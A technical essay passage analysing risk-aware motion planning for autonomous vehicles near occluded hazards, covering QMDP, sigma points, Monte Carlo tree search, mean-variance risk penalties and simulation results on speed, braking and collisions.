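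*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) applies QMDP to a problem more like the van in the fog. A large parked vehicle hides a pedestrian crossing, and the planner chooses what percentage of the desired speed to drive at, in steps of ten percentage points. It earns 100 points for reaching the end of the road, loses 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and loses 5 for exceeding 6 m/s when it cannot see a pedestrian. Thornton considered QMDP suitable on the grounds that the actions do not gather information, but driving past the parked vehicle would reveal the crossing.

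In a simulation with a pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 m/s and got stuck. The steering software planned a shorter distance ahead at low speeds, so it could no longer find a path around the obstruction. With a simpler rule, which reduced speed in proportion to how much of the road was out of view, the car got past but narrowly missed the pedestrian. Thornton describes the QMDP version as too conservative. One possible reason is that the planner started with a uniform prior, which assumes a 50% chance that a pedestrian is there. Thornton, Lewis and colleagues later ran a POMDP speed controller for the same problem in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course (*Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2018).

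Thornton's problem has fewer than 3,000 states (11 speeds and about 120 positions, with or without a pedestrian), so a computer can work out the best action for each one in advance. A motorway with several vehicles at different speeds has far too many states for this, so Naghshvar and colleagues' planner calculates the values during the drive, and only for a few states.

### Turning the belief into scenarios

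For a yes-or-no unknown, such as whether a van is there, the planner considers every value with a probability above zero. One such unknown gives two scenarios, and ten give 1,024. The method therefore suits a road with one or two uncertain spots better than a street lined with parked vans, any of which might hide a pedestrian.

The speed of another car can take any value in a range, so the planner has to pick a few representative ones. It does this with the unscented transform, a method that Julier and Uhlmann, in *Unscented Filtering and Nonlinear Estimation*, recommend as more accurate than approximating a system with straight lines and no more expensive to compute. The representative values are called sigma points. Suppose that the tracking software estimates a speed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The three sigma points and their weights are then

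- μ, with weight W₀
- μ + σ/√(1 − W₀), with weight (1 − W₀)/2
- μ − σ/√(1 − W₀), with weight (1 − W₀)/2

The designer chooses W₀, the weight of the middle point. With W₀ = 0.5, the two outer points have weights of 0.25 each and lie 1.41 standard deviations from the mean. The three points then have a weighted mean of μ and a weighted variance of 0.25 × 2σ² + 0.25 × 2σ² = σ², the same as the original estimate. If the estimate is 18 m/s with a standard deviation of 3 m/s, the planner considers speeds of 13.8, 18 and 22.2 m/s.

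With n continuous unknowns there are 2n + 1 sigma points. The Qualcomm planner describes each vehicle with six numbers (position, velocity and acceleration, each along and across the road), which gives 13 points for one vehicle. Adding a van that may or may not be there doubles this to 26. The number of points grows linearly with the number of continuous unknowns, whereas a grid with three values for each of the six numbers would have 729 points.

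Matching the mean and spread does not reproduce the whole distribution. If a car ahead will either stop or continue at full speed, the distribution of its future speed has two peaks, and the middle sigma point would be an unlikely speed between them. RA-QMDP can handle this by treating the car's intention as a yes-or-no unknown and giving each intention its own set of sigma points.

Two details of the method could also distort the results. The planner discards sigma points that are physically impossible, such as a car placed off the road or overlapping another vehicle. If it discards only one of a pair, the remaining points no longer have the right mean unless it also adjusts the weights. The paper also allows W₀ to be negative, which can make the calculated variance negative. If W₀ = −1, the outer points have weights of 1 each, and an action worth −10 at the middle point and 0 at the outer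 ones has a calculated variance of −200. A planner that subtracts variance as a penalty for risk would then raise that action's score instead of lowering it. The published tests avoid this problem by using W₀ = 0.5.

A planner can also draw scenarios at random instead of choosing them deliberately. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws 64 possible futures for the surrounding traffic and weights them equally. To cover rare hazards better, it later refines the chosen path using a second sample that deliberately includes more dangerous behaviour by other road users.

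### Valuing each action in each scenario

In the motorway tests, the planner chooses between five actions. Each is a band of permitted acceleration, in m/s²: −8 to −2, −2 to −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 to 2. Within the band, the acceleration follows the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how a driver approaches a desired speed and keeps a safe distance:

a = a_max · [1 − (v/v_desired)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

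Here s is the distance to whatever is ahead and s* is the safe distance at the current speed. At 20 m/s on a clear road, with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and a desired speed of 29.2 m/s, the formula gives an acceleration of 1.56 m/s². If the bands only limit this figure, the five actions then produce accelerations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 1.56 m/s².

The planner plans 15 decisions ahead, which at two decisions per second is 7.5 seconds. That is just about long enough to complete a comfortable stop from 105 km/h, with a response time of 0.25 seconds and braking at 4 m/s².

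Fifteen decisions with five options each make about 30 billion possible sequences, far too many to simulate. Monte Carlo tree search tries a small fraction of them and concentrates on those that look promising. It builds a tree in which each node is a situation and each branch is an action. Each trial, or query, starts at the root, which is the present situation, and follows branches until it reaches a situation the search has not tried before. From there it completes the drive with a simple default policy, which here follows the intelligent driver model but never accelerates. The search then adds up the trial's costs and updates the average value of every action the trial used.

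In ordinary tree search, the choice of branch at each node follows a formula called UCT. It picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the situation, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the action there, and C is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second favours actions with few trials, since their averages are less reliable.

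For each decision, the planner divides a budget of 20,000 queries equally among the scenarios. With two scenarios, each gets 10,000 queries, even if their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. With 26, each gets about 770, and with 1,024, each gets about 20.

During these simulated drives, the planner predicts its own car's motion perfectly and assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. Once it has chosen an action, it passes the acceleration band to a lower-level motion planner, which runs 20 times a second. The motion planner may not accelerate more than the band allows, but it may brake harder if safety requires. So if a van comes into view just after one decision, the car can brake without waiting half a second for the next.

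### The mean-variance rule

The tree searches produce a value for every action in every scenario. For each action, the planner calculates the weighted mean of these values, Q, and their weighted variance, σ², which is the average squared distance from the mean. It then picks the action with the highest

Q − α · σ²

where α sets how strongly the planner avoids risk. With α = 0 it is risk-neutral and compares averages alone. The main tests use α = 0.01.

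A simplified decision with two actions and two scenarios shows the effect. Suppose that the tree searches have produced these values:

| Action | Road clear | Object there |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | −100 |
| Slow down | −10 | −20 |

Keeping speed costs nothing on a clear road but leads to violent braking or a crash if there is an object. Slowing down always costs some time, and a little more if the car then has to stop. If p is the probability of an object, the means are

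Q_keep = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−100) = −100p

Q_slow = (1 − p) × (−10) + p × (−20) = −10 − 10p

With only two scenarios, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two values. The difference is 100 for keeping speed and 10 for slowing down, so

σ²_keep = 10,000 · p(1 − p)

σ²_slow = 100 · p(1 − p)

At p = 0.1, the weight in the Qualcomm paper, keeping speed has a mean of −10 and a variance of 900, while slowing down has a mean of −11 and a variance of 9. The scores are then:

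| α | Keep speed | Slow down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −11 | Keep speed |
| 0.01 | −19 | −11.1 | Slow down |
| 0.1 | −100 | −11.9 | Slow down |

To find the probability at which the planner switches, we set the score for slowing down above the score for keeping speed:

−10 − 10p − 100α · p(1 − p) > −100p − 10,000α · p(1 − p)

Collecting the terms gives

90p + 9,900α · p(1 − p) > 10

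With α = 0, the second term disappears and the planner slows down if p is above 10/90, or 0.111. With α = 0.01, the switching point is the solution of

99p² − 189p + 10 = 0

which is p = (189 − √31,761)/198, or about 0.054. (The other solution is greater than 1, so it can't be a probability.) With α = 0.1, the equation becomes

99p² − 108p + 1 = 0

and the switching point is about 0.009. Compared with the risk-neutral planner, an α of 0.01 roughly halves the probability at which the car slows down, and an α of 0.1 divides it by 12.

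When p is small, raising α has nearly the same effect as raising the crash penalty. The variance of keeping speed is then close to 10,000p, so with α = 0.01 the score is about −100p − 100p, as if the penalty for hitting the object were 200 instead of 100. With α = 0.1, it is as if the penalty were 1,100.

These settings are far from making the car slow down at a realistic hazard probability. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a detection probability of 0.1, the presence probability was about 0.00009. At that probability, α would have to be about 11 for the planner to slow down in this example, which is over a thousand times the value in the main tests.

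### Why α depends on the units of cost

The α values 0.01 and 0.1 can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the costs. If Q is in points, the variance is in points squared, so α must be in 1/points for the subtraction to make sense.

Suppose that a designer multiplies every cost by ten, so that keeping speed costs 0 or 1,000 and slowing down costs 100 or 200. Nothing about the road or the designer's preferences has changed, and a risk-neutral planner still switches at 0.111. But the means have grown by a factor of 10 and the variances by a factor of 100. The condition for slowing down is now

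900p + 990,000α · p(1 − p) > 100

Dividing both sides by ten gives the original condition with 99,000α in place of 9,900α. A planner with α = 0.01 therefore switches at 0.009 instead of 0.054. To restore the old behaviour, the designer has to reduce α to 0.001.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) proposes six axioms that any sensible measure of risk in robotics should satisfy. One of them, positive homogeneity, requires that multiplying all costs by a factor multiplies the risk by the same factor. Subtracting α times the variance breaks this rule. Variance also has other faults, such as counting unusually good outcomes against an action.

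A longer planning horizon adds more seconds of delay to the cost, and a higher crash penalty widens the cost gap between the scenarios. Either change alters the scale of the costs and so calls for a new α. Naghshvar and colleagues do not list the weights in their cost function, so nobody can use their α of 0.01 in another planner and expect the same caution.

RA-QMDP also measures risk only as variation between scenarios. Within each scenario, tree search averages the results of its trials, so the planner's variance calculation leaves out any spread among them. This matters little in the Qualcomm tests, because the simulated vehicles move predictably once the scenario is fixed. But if a simulated pedestrian had a 5% chance of stepping out at each moment, the danger would lower the mean without raising the variance.

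Newer methods account for risk throughout the tree. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that stores a distribution of results for each action at each node instead of a single average. Given a choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10, an ordinary search rates the two equally, while this one considers the worst outcomes at every step and chooses the certain 5. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) builds a different risk measure into the search and proves that the value at the root converges to the correct one.

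### Forced exploration at the root

The hand calculation assumed that all four values were accurate, but ordinary tree search doesn't estimate them all accurately. It is designed to find the best action in one known situation, so UCT mostly stops trying an action once it looks bad, and that action's average stays rough. This is efficient in a single tree, where a bad action doesn't need a precise score. But RA-QMDP combines the scores from several trees, and an action that is bad in one scenario may be the best in another.

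In the example, keeping speed is the best action on a clear road and by far the worst if there is an object. Suppose C is 10 and each scenario gets 10,000 queries. In the clear scenario, UCT tries slowing down only about nine times, because it is 10 points worse. In the object scenario, the gap is 80 points, so UCT tries keeping speed only once. That trial uses the default policy for the rest of the drive, so the search doesn't measure how well the car could recover with better braking.

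Suppose the trial gives −160, when the true value with good braking is −100. At p = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the true value gives keeping speed a score of −9.75, slightly better than −10.55 for slowing down. The wrong value lowers the mean from −5 to −8 and raises the variance from 475 to 1,216, because variance depends on the square of the difference between the outcomes with and without a hazard. The score drops to −20.2, and the planner wrongly slows down. Half a second later, a new search may get −90 from its one trial, and the planner will speed up again. The variance penalty makes the planner more sensitive to this kind of error than a risk-neutral planner.

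To prevent this, Naghshvar and colleagues change how the search chooses actions at the root. With probability ε, it ignores UCT and takes whichever action it has tried least in that scenario. With probability 1 − ε, it follows UCT as before. Further down the tree it always follows UCT, since only the first action needs an accurate value in every scenario. With ε = 1, each of the five actions gets exactly a fifth of the trials, or 2,000 per scenario if there are two scenarios. (The paper describes this as choosing "almost at random", but its formula produces an even rotation.)

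They compared four values of ε in the stationary-object simulation, with a sensor range of 60 metres and α = 0.01:

| ε | Average speed (m/s) | Maximum jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 16.4 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 19.2 | 3.0 |

With ε at 0 or 0.2, the car constantly accelerated and braked, so it could be speeding up when the object appeared. More exploration made it faster and smoother overall, although jerk was slightly lower at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1, and the car was 20 km/h slower. The paper gives one figure for each setting and no spread over repeated runs, so it isn't clear how much of this pattern is noise.

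There was already a theoretical case against using UCT at the root. UCT comes from a problem about slot machines in which every pull costs money, so a player should stop pulling the bad ones early. In a simulation, trying a bad action uses only computing time. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, therefore proposed using a more exploratory rule for the first action and UCT for the rest, as RA-QMDP does. One of their rules gives half the trials to the action that currently looks best and divides the other half among the remaining actions. In random decision trees and a sailing problem, their two-stage methods usually chose better first actions than UCT did. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) similarly argues that more exploration lets a search confirm that bad actions are bad.

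The methods in these papers still search for the best action in a single tree. RA-QMDP requires an accurate value for every action in every scenario, which is a better reason to split queries evenly. However, Naghshvar and colleagues warn that ε close to 1 could be inefficient when there are many actions, and they suggest a search that adapts to the variance as future work. With 100 actions and 26 scenarios, an even split of 20,000 queries would leave fewer than eight for each combination.

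Some of that work now exists for games. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS*, Kowalski, Ciężkowski and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of simulations among scenario trees in three tabletop games with hidden cards. Five to ten trees generally worked best, and 25 did worse because each tree got less search. Giving extra simulations to the trees where the best move was least certain had mixed results, and in one game it lowered the win rate by more than ten percentage points when the final choice depended on the number of visits. It worked better to pool the statistics from all the trees, pick one promising move and try it in every tree. When each tree then voted for a move, this raised the win rate by 2 to 5 percentage points in two of the games and made almost no difference in the third. This rule would suit RA-QMDP because no action is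 neglected in just one scenario, but it is untested for driving.

Faster computing has also made the even split less of a burden. Jin and colleagues' planner tries all nine possible manoeuvres in all 64 scenarios before switching to UCT-style selection. It takes 9 to 14 milliseconds per decision on a server processor, and they cite results suggesting that a chip suitable for cars would take about 2.2 times as long. On the hardest scenes of nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving, it scored 84.2 out of 100 with reactive traffic, compared with 82.8 for a slower planner that does not use the QMDP shortcut. Jin and colleagues' planner averages the scenarios without a variance penalty, so these results support QMDP and fast search but not the risk-averse part of the Qualcomm method.

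### A merging car with an uncertain speed

Naghshvar and colleagues also tested the planner with a continuous unknown, the speed of a merging car. The ego vehicle is on a motorway, and the other car is approaching on a slip road, partly hidden by trees or a difference in height. Both start at 20 m/s. The planner knows everything about the merging car except its speed, which it measures with noise that is large at first and shrinks the longer it tracks the car. With W₀ = 0.5, the planner considers three scenarios, in which the merging car travels at the measured speed, 1.41 standard deviations above it, or 1.41 standard deviations below it.

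RA-QMDP was compared with a planner that was given the merging car's true speed and one that treated each noisy measurement of it as correct. In the reported run, the early measurements were too low. The planner that treated them as correct accelerated to pass the merging car, then braked sharply a few seconds later when passing proved impossible. RA-QMDP included a scenario in which the car was faster than measured, so it slowed down to let the car in, though with some delay because passing still looked possible in its other two scenarios.

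| At the merge point | True speed known | Noisy speed trusted | RA-QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to merging car (m) | 28.6 | 15.8 | 30.7 |
| Time headway (s) | 1.27 | 0.54 | 1.41 |
| Maximum jerk (m/s³) | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Ego vehicle's speed (m/s) | 19.6 | 20.4 | 18.3 |

Time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, in seconds. The merging car was travelling at 25.5 m/s in all three cases, so it was already pulling away. Even so, the planner that trusted the measurements had a gap of 15.8 metres, less than the 19.1 metres required by the paper's safe-distance formula. The formula assumes that the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 4 m/s². RA-QMDP was going more slowly, so it needed only 8.4 metres, and it had more than three times that distance.

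The result comes from a single noise pattern that favoured caution. If the early measurements had been too high, the planner that trusted them would have stayed behind the merging car, and RA-QMDP might have gained nothing or lost some time. The test also didn't include RA-QMDP without its variance penalty (α = 0). Considering three speeds instead of one might have been enough on its own to make the car slow down.

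## How speed and braking change with the assumed probability

In the merging test, the planner treated the other car's existence as certain and only its speed as uncertain. The main experiment by Naghshvar and colleagues compares planners that assume different probabilities that a hazard exists at all.

### A stationary object 400 metres ahead

In the stationary-object simulation, three planners each control a car approaching an object 400 metres ahead, with a desired speed of 29.17 m/s (105 km/h). All three use tree search, but they assign different probabilities to an object being at the edge of sensor range. The first assumes a probability of 0, the second 1, and the third, RA-QMDP, uses the weight of 0.1. The imagined object stays at the edge of sensor range as the car moves, so with a range of 60 metres, the car drives 340 metres before the imagined object coincides with the real one.

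Naghshvar and colleagues repeated this for a series of sensor ranges and plotted average speed against the highest jerk in each run. The planner that assumed a clear road averaged the desired speed but had the highest jerk, because it had to brake immediately when the object came into range. With a sensor range below 53 metres, it could not avoid a crash. The planner that always assumed an object settled at a much lower speed and had the lowest jerk, because it had time to stop gently. RA-QMDP fell between the two on both measures.

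The averages must cover only the approach, because a car that stops for an object cannot average its full desired speed over the whole run.

The comparison also changes the assumed probability and the effect of the variance penalty at the same time. The first two planners each consider a single scenario, so the penalty has no effect on them. RA-QMDP uses a probability of 0.1 and a penalty with α = 0.01. To isolate the effect of the probability, we need a run with the same probability and no penalty, which the paper reports only for a range of 60 metres.

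### Results at a sensor range of 60 metres

The table gives all six versions of RA-QMDP that the paper tested at this range. α is the strength of the variance penalty, and ε is the amount of forced exploration at the root of the search. The stopping distances come from the paper and assume braking at 4 m/s². The last column gives the required deceleration, calculated from each average speed using the formula.

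| α | ε | Average speed (m/s) | Maximum jerk (m/s³) | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² (m) | Required deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 23.17 | 3.6 | 75.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 19.17 | 3.0 | 53.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 18.93 | 4.0 | 52.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 13.67 | 2.7 | 28.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 16.42 | 4.1 | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 16.48 | 5.5 | 40.2 | 2.4 |

Assigning the object a probability of 0.1 lowered the risk-neutral car's speed by 6 m/s, from 29.17 to 23.17. The variance penalty lowered it by another 4 m/s. Even at this setting, the assumed probability slowed the car more than risk aversion did.

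The paper calls the risk-neutral result risky because the car would need 75.9 metres to stop and can see only 60. The stopping distance assumes comfortable braking at 4 m/s². The car could stop within the 60 metres by braking harder, at 5.0 m/s², and its brakes can deliver 8 m/s².

A better argument for the lower speed is that the car may detect the object late. The paper defines sensor range by a 10% chance of detection, so most detections would come at shorter distances. With a response time of 0.25 seconds and full braking, the car needs 60.5 metres to stop from the full desired speed, which leaves no margin for late detection. At 23.17 m/s it can still stop if it first detects the object at 39 metres, and at 19.17 m/s that distance falls to 28 metres.

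More risk aversion did not always make the drive smoother. Raising α from 0 (risk-neutral) to 0.01 lowered the maximum jerk from 3.6 to 3.0 m/s³, but raising it to 0.1 increased the jerk to 4.0, while the speed hardly changed. Naghshvar and colleagues say that a very large α hurts robustness because the variance then dominates the score. Errors in the tree searches' variance estimates also count ten times as much at α = 0.1 as at 0.01.

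Comparing only jerk also makes the risk-neutral run look better than it probably was. Suppose each car is driving steadily at its average speed when it detects the object at 60 metres, starts braking at once, and increases its braking at its maximum recorded jerk. To stop in time, the risk-neutral car would have to reach a deceleration of about 6.9 m/s², compared with 3.8 for α = 0.01 and 3.5 for α = 0.1. These peaks are higher than the required decelerations in the table because the braking builds up gradually. A passenger would probably notice the difference between peak decelerations of 6.9 and 3.8 more than the difference between jerks of 3.6 and 3.0.

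In the last two rows, where the car kept speeding up and slowing down, it may have been going well above 16 m/s when the object appeared. Its required deceleration would then have been higher than 2.4 m/s².

Differences of 0.6 or 1.0 m/s³ in maximum jerk may mean little without repeated runs or error bars, because a single moment determines the maximum. The 4 m/s drop in speed is more convincing.

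### Sweeping the probability in a small model

The paper tests three probabilities, and the gap between 0 and 0.1 contains nearly every realistic value. A small model can fill it in. The model is purely an illustration and leaves out the tree search, the variance penalty and crashes. It picks the speed v that minimises

(29.17 − v)² + 26.9 · p · b(v)²

where p is the probability of an object at the sensor range and b(v) is the required deceleration, with a range of 60 metres and a response time of 0.25 seconds. The first term is the penalty for driving below the desired speed. The second is the penalty for hard braking, multiplied by p because the car has to brake only if the object is there. The number 26.9 makes the model match the risk-neutral run, so that the best speed at p = 0.1 is 23.17 m/s.

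| p | Best speed (m/s) | Best speed (km/h) | Required deceleration (m/s²) | Delay per km (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2 | 105 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 29.0 | 105 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 28.0 | 101 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 23.2 | 83 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 75 | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 17.4 | 63 | 2.7 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 53 | 2.0 | 33.1 |

Between p = 0 and p = 0.01 the car slows by about 4 km/h. Between 0.01 and 0.1 it slows by another 18. To see why, we set the derivative of the cost to zero:

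29.17 − v = 26.9 · p · b(v) · b′(v)

Here b′(v) is how much the required deceleration rises for each extra m/s. At the desired speed, b is 8.07 and b′ is 0.59, so for small p the car slows by about 128p m/s, or 0.13 m/s at p = 0.001. The car gives up speed on every stretch of road but benefits only on the fraction p that contains an object.

At the presence probability of 0.00009 calculated earlier, the car would slow by about 0.01 m/s. If comfort were all that mattered, a planner using a realistic probability would drive through the fog almost as if the road were clear.

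As p rises further, each increase has less effect. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the speed by 2.4 m/s, almost as much as the 2.5 m/s drop from raising it from 0.5 to 1. At high p, the car is already driving slowly enough to stop gently, so there is little hard braking left to avoid. Each further reduction in speed also carries a larger penalty than the last.

The speeds depend on a braking weight calibrated to one simulated run, so the shape of the curve is more informative than the individual values.

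### When hard braking is no longer enough

In the small model, a required deceleration of 12 m/s² is only more unpleasant than one of 8 m/s², but a real car cannot brake at 12 m/s² and would hit the object. This hardly matters at a range of 60 metres on a dry road, because 105 km/h is almost exactly the highest speed from which the car can make an emergency stop in that distance. The results at 60 metres are therefore mainly about comfort.

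With a shorter range or a slippery road, the crash penalty takes over. Suppose that a crash costs 100 times as much as an emergency stop at 8 m/s². In the model's units the stop costs 26.9 × 8², or about 1,720, so the crash costs about 172,000. The planner can keep its desired speed and risk the crash, or slow to the highest speed from which full braking still works. If the object is there, the car brakes as hard as it can in either case, so the braking penalty cancels out. Slowing down is worthwhile if

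p × 172,000 > (29.17 − v_stop)²

where v_stop is that highest speed.

| Conditions | v_stop | Slowing to v_stop pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m range, dry road (8 m/s²) | 29.0 m/s (105 km/h) | 1 in 12 million |
| 50 m range, dry road (8 m/s²) | 26.4 m/s (95 km/h) | 1 in 22,000 |
| 60 m range, slippery road (3.9 m/s²) | 20.7 m/s (75 km/h) | 1 in 2,400 |

In the second row, a planner with p = 0.00009 (about 1 in 11,000) should slow by 10 km/h, although comfort would justify almost no slowing. On the slippery road, the same p is too low to justify slowing, because slowing by 30 km/h carries a much larger penalty. A designer who thinks a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an emergency stop would divide all three thresholds by ten, and the car would slow on the slippery road as well.

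The best speed also stays the same over a wide range of probabilities. With a sensor range of 50 metres on a dry road, it is 26.4 m/s for any p between about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 50. At lower probabilities the crash is too unlikely to justify slowing down, and at higher ones an even lower speed is better for comfort. Between these limits, a planner doesn't need a precise p, but it does need accurate values for its sensor range and braking, because these determine v_stop.

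A fixed crash cost is a simplification, since a faster impact does more harm. But even a car travelling at 27 m/s with 50 metres of range, which is only 0.6 m/s too fast to stop in time, hits the object at about 22 km/h.

### Simulations with hidden road users

Other researchers have tested how caution affects safety and travel time when a vehicle or pedestrian may be hidden behind an obstruction. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2023) turns the danger from hidden road users into a speed limit. For each unseen stretch of lane, the method assumes that a hidden vehicle could be anywhere on it, travelling at any speed up to a maximum. It works out how many of these possible vehicles could reach each point on the car's route within a set time. It then multiplies the result by the length of the stretch, because a longer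 stretch is more likely to contain a vehicle.

The speed limit falls linearly as this risk rises, down to a minimum that keeps the car moving. The calculation, called simplified reachability quantification, takes a few milliseconds because a formula replaces the thousands of simulated vehicles that Yu and colleagues used.

Park and colleagues compared their planner, which uses this graded speed limit ("graded" in the table), with one that ignored hidden road users ("ignore") and one that allowed for everything a hidden road user might do ("worst case"). They ran each of five scenarios 500 times in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a hidden road user whose route crossed the car's.

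| Scenario | Collisions, ignore | Collisions, graded | Time, ignore (s) | Time, graded (s) | Time, worst case (s) | Runs frozen, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 6.0% | 14.2 | 20.6 | 31.5 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 15.0 | 16.8 | 27.3 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 1.4% | 8.8 | 13.0 | 21.6 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 11.1 | 17.4 | 27.6 | 0% |
| 5 | 24.0% | 10.0% | 12.6 | 13.8 | 30.3 | 97.8% |

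According to the paper's summary, the graded limit made crossings take 1.48 times as long, but cut collisions by a factor of up to 6.14 and discomfort by a factor of up to 5.03. The crossing-time and collision figures match scenario 3, which had the largest safety gain. Averaged over all five scenarios, the collision rate fell from 10.0% to 3.6%, a factor of 2.8, and crossing time rose by a factor of 1.3. The collision reductions in scenarios 2 and 4 are based on few crashes, with a drop from three to one in scenario 2 and from six to two in scenario 4.

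The discomfort score counts acceleration or braking beyond 4 m/s² and averages the excess over the whole drive. A longer drive therefore gets a lower score even if the braking is just as hard. In scenario 3, the score fell by a factor of about 5, but the total excess fell by a factor of about 3.5.

The worst-case planner had no collisions, but in scenarios 1 and 5 it usually stopped and never crossed. Stopping avoids collisions, so these results are little help in working out how to drive through those two scenarios. The graded method's minimum speed prevents freezing but means the car sometimes proceeds when it could not stop in time. In scenario 5, which involves hidden pedestrians, the graded method still had a collision in one run out of ten.

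Unlike the work above, *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) varies p directly. Its simulated car approaches a large parked obstacle, such as a bus, at 10 m/s. A pedestrian behind the obstacle steps out when the car is between 10 and 25 metres away, and may then hesitate, stop, turn back or speed up. The planner starts with a chosen probability that a pedestrian is there, and does not lower it while the view is blocked. In a test without this safeguard, the probability fell to zero before the car could see behind the obstacle, and the car sped up and hit the pedestrian.

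| Assumed probability | Collision rate | Crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 7.1 |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.7 |

Each row averages 600 runs, and the standard errors on the collision rates are 1 to 2 percentage points, too small for chance to explain the decline. Raising the assumed probability from 0 to 0.2 cut the collision rate by 46 percentage points and added 0.7 seconds. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the rate by only 7 points and added 0.9 seconds. As in the small model, the first increases have the greatest effect.

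The caution the car needed depended on how the pedestrian behaved. With a hesitant pedestrian, an assumed probability of 0.2 cut collisions from 39% to 3%. With one who rushed out at the last moment, collisions fell from 100% to 47% at 0.2 and disappeared only at 0.8.

However, every run included a pedestrian, so the true probability was 1, and the planner naturally did better as the assumed probability approached 1. The experiment doesn't measure how much needless slowing and braking an assumed probability of 0.8 causes on the many streets where nobody is there. Crossing times cover only the runs without a collision, which were a quarter of the runs at an assumed probability of 0. The car could steer as well as brake, so the gains do not come from speed alone.

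Chen and colleagues also tested a simple rule that slows the car to a fixed low speed near the obstacle. Successful crossings under this rule took 7.8 seconds, the same as with the planner at an assumed probability of 0.4, but the car collided in 41% of runs, compared with 12% for the planner. Two cars can lose the same amount of time but differ greatly in safety, depending on where they slow down and how they react when the pedestrian appears.

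*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) presents an earlier model of the same situation and covers the case in which no pedestrian is there. A simulated driver approaches a parked vehicle at 10 m/s. When the driver assumes a 20% chance that a pedestrian is behind the vehicle, it slows down, sees that the road is clear, and speeds up again. When it assumes a 0% chance, it passes at close to full speed. The paper shows one run of each and does not report the average delay.

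A planner can also start by fixing how much risk it will accept. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) simulated a car approaching a crossing hidden by a parked truck. Their controller intervenes only if the estimated chance of a safe crossing falls below a target. With a 90% target, the car took an average of 27 seconds from 180 metres away, compared with 55 seconds for a controller that braked whenever the estimated risk was above zero. The car crossed safely in 49 of 50 trials with the first controller and in all 50 with the second.

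From a different starting point and with a target of 95%, the two controllers' times were 23.5 and 31.4 seconds, and each had one collision in 50 trials. Fifty trials are too few to confirm that either controller met the target, because one collision in 50 is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 10%. The simulated crossing was also unusually busy, with a new pedestrian appearing about every six seconds.

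### What driving slowly costs

In most of these simulations a hazard is always present, so caution helps far more often than it would on a real road. In scenario 3 of Park and colleagues, the graded speed limit added 4.2 seconds and prevented a collision in 7.2% of crossings. Suppose only one real crossing in 1,000 has a hidden vehicle on a conflicting course, and the delay is the same at crossings without one. The speed limit would then prevent one collision in about 14,000 crossings and add a total of 16 hours of delay. If only one crossing in 100,000 had a hidden vehicle, preventing one collision would add about 1,600 hours. Many people would accept 16 hours of delay to prevent a serious crash, but whether 1,600 hours is acceptable is harder to judge.

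For the van in the fog, with a range of 60 metres, the risk-neutral planner takes 15 minutes longer over 100 kilometres than one that assumes a clear road, and the planner with α = 0.01 takes another 15 minutes. This slower planner reduces the deceleration required to stop for a stationary vehicle from 5.0 to 3.3 m/s². If there is one stopped vehicle every 100 kilometres, that reduction adds 15 minutes of travel per stop, and if there is one every 2,000 kilometres, it adds five hours. These figures exclude the benefit of the extra margin for late detection, which may matter more than the gentler stop.

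In the hill-crest simulation by Nyberg and colleagues, slowing early removed the need for emergency braking by the car's safety filter. Slowing early therefore does not always make the drive jerkier or more hesitant.

A slow car may also endanger the traffic behind it. The review *Driving speed and the risk of road crashes* found that crash rates are higher where vehicles' speeds differ more. Vehicles that drove much faster than the surrounding traffic had higher crash rates in every study, but the evidence on much slower vehicles was inconclusive. The review therefore does not support the common claim that a slow car is as dangerous as a fast one.

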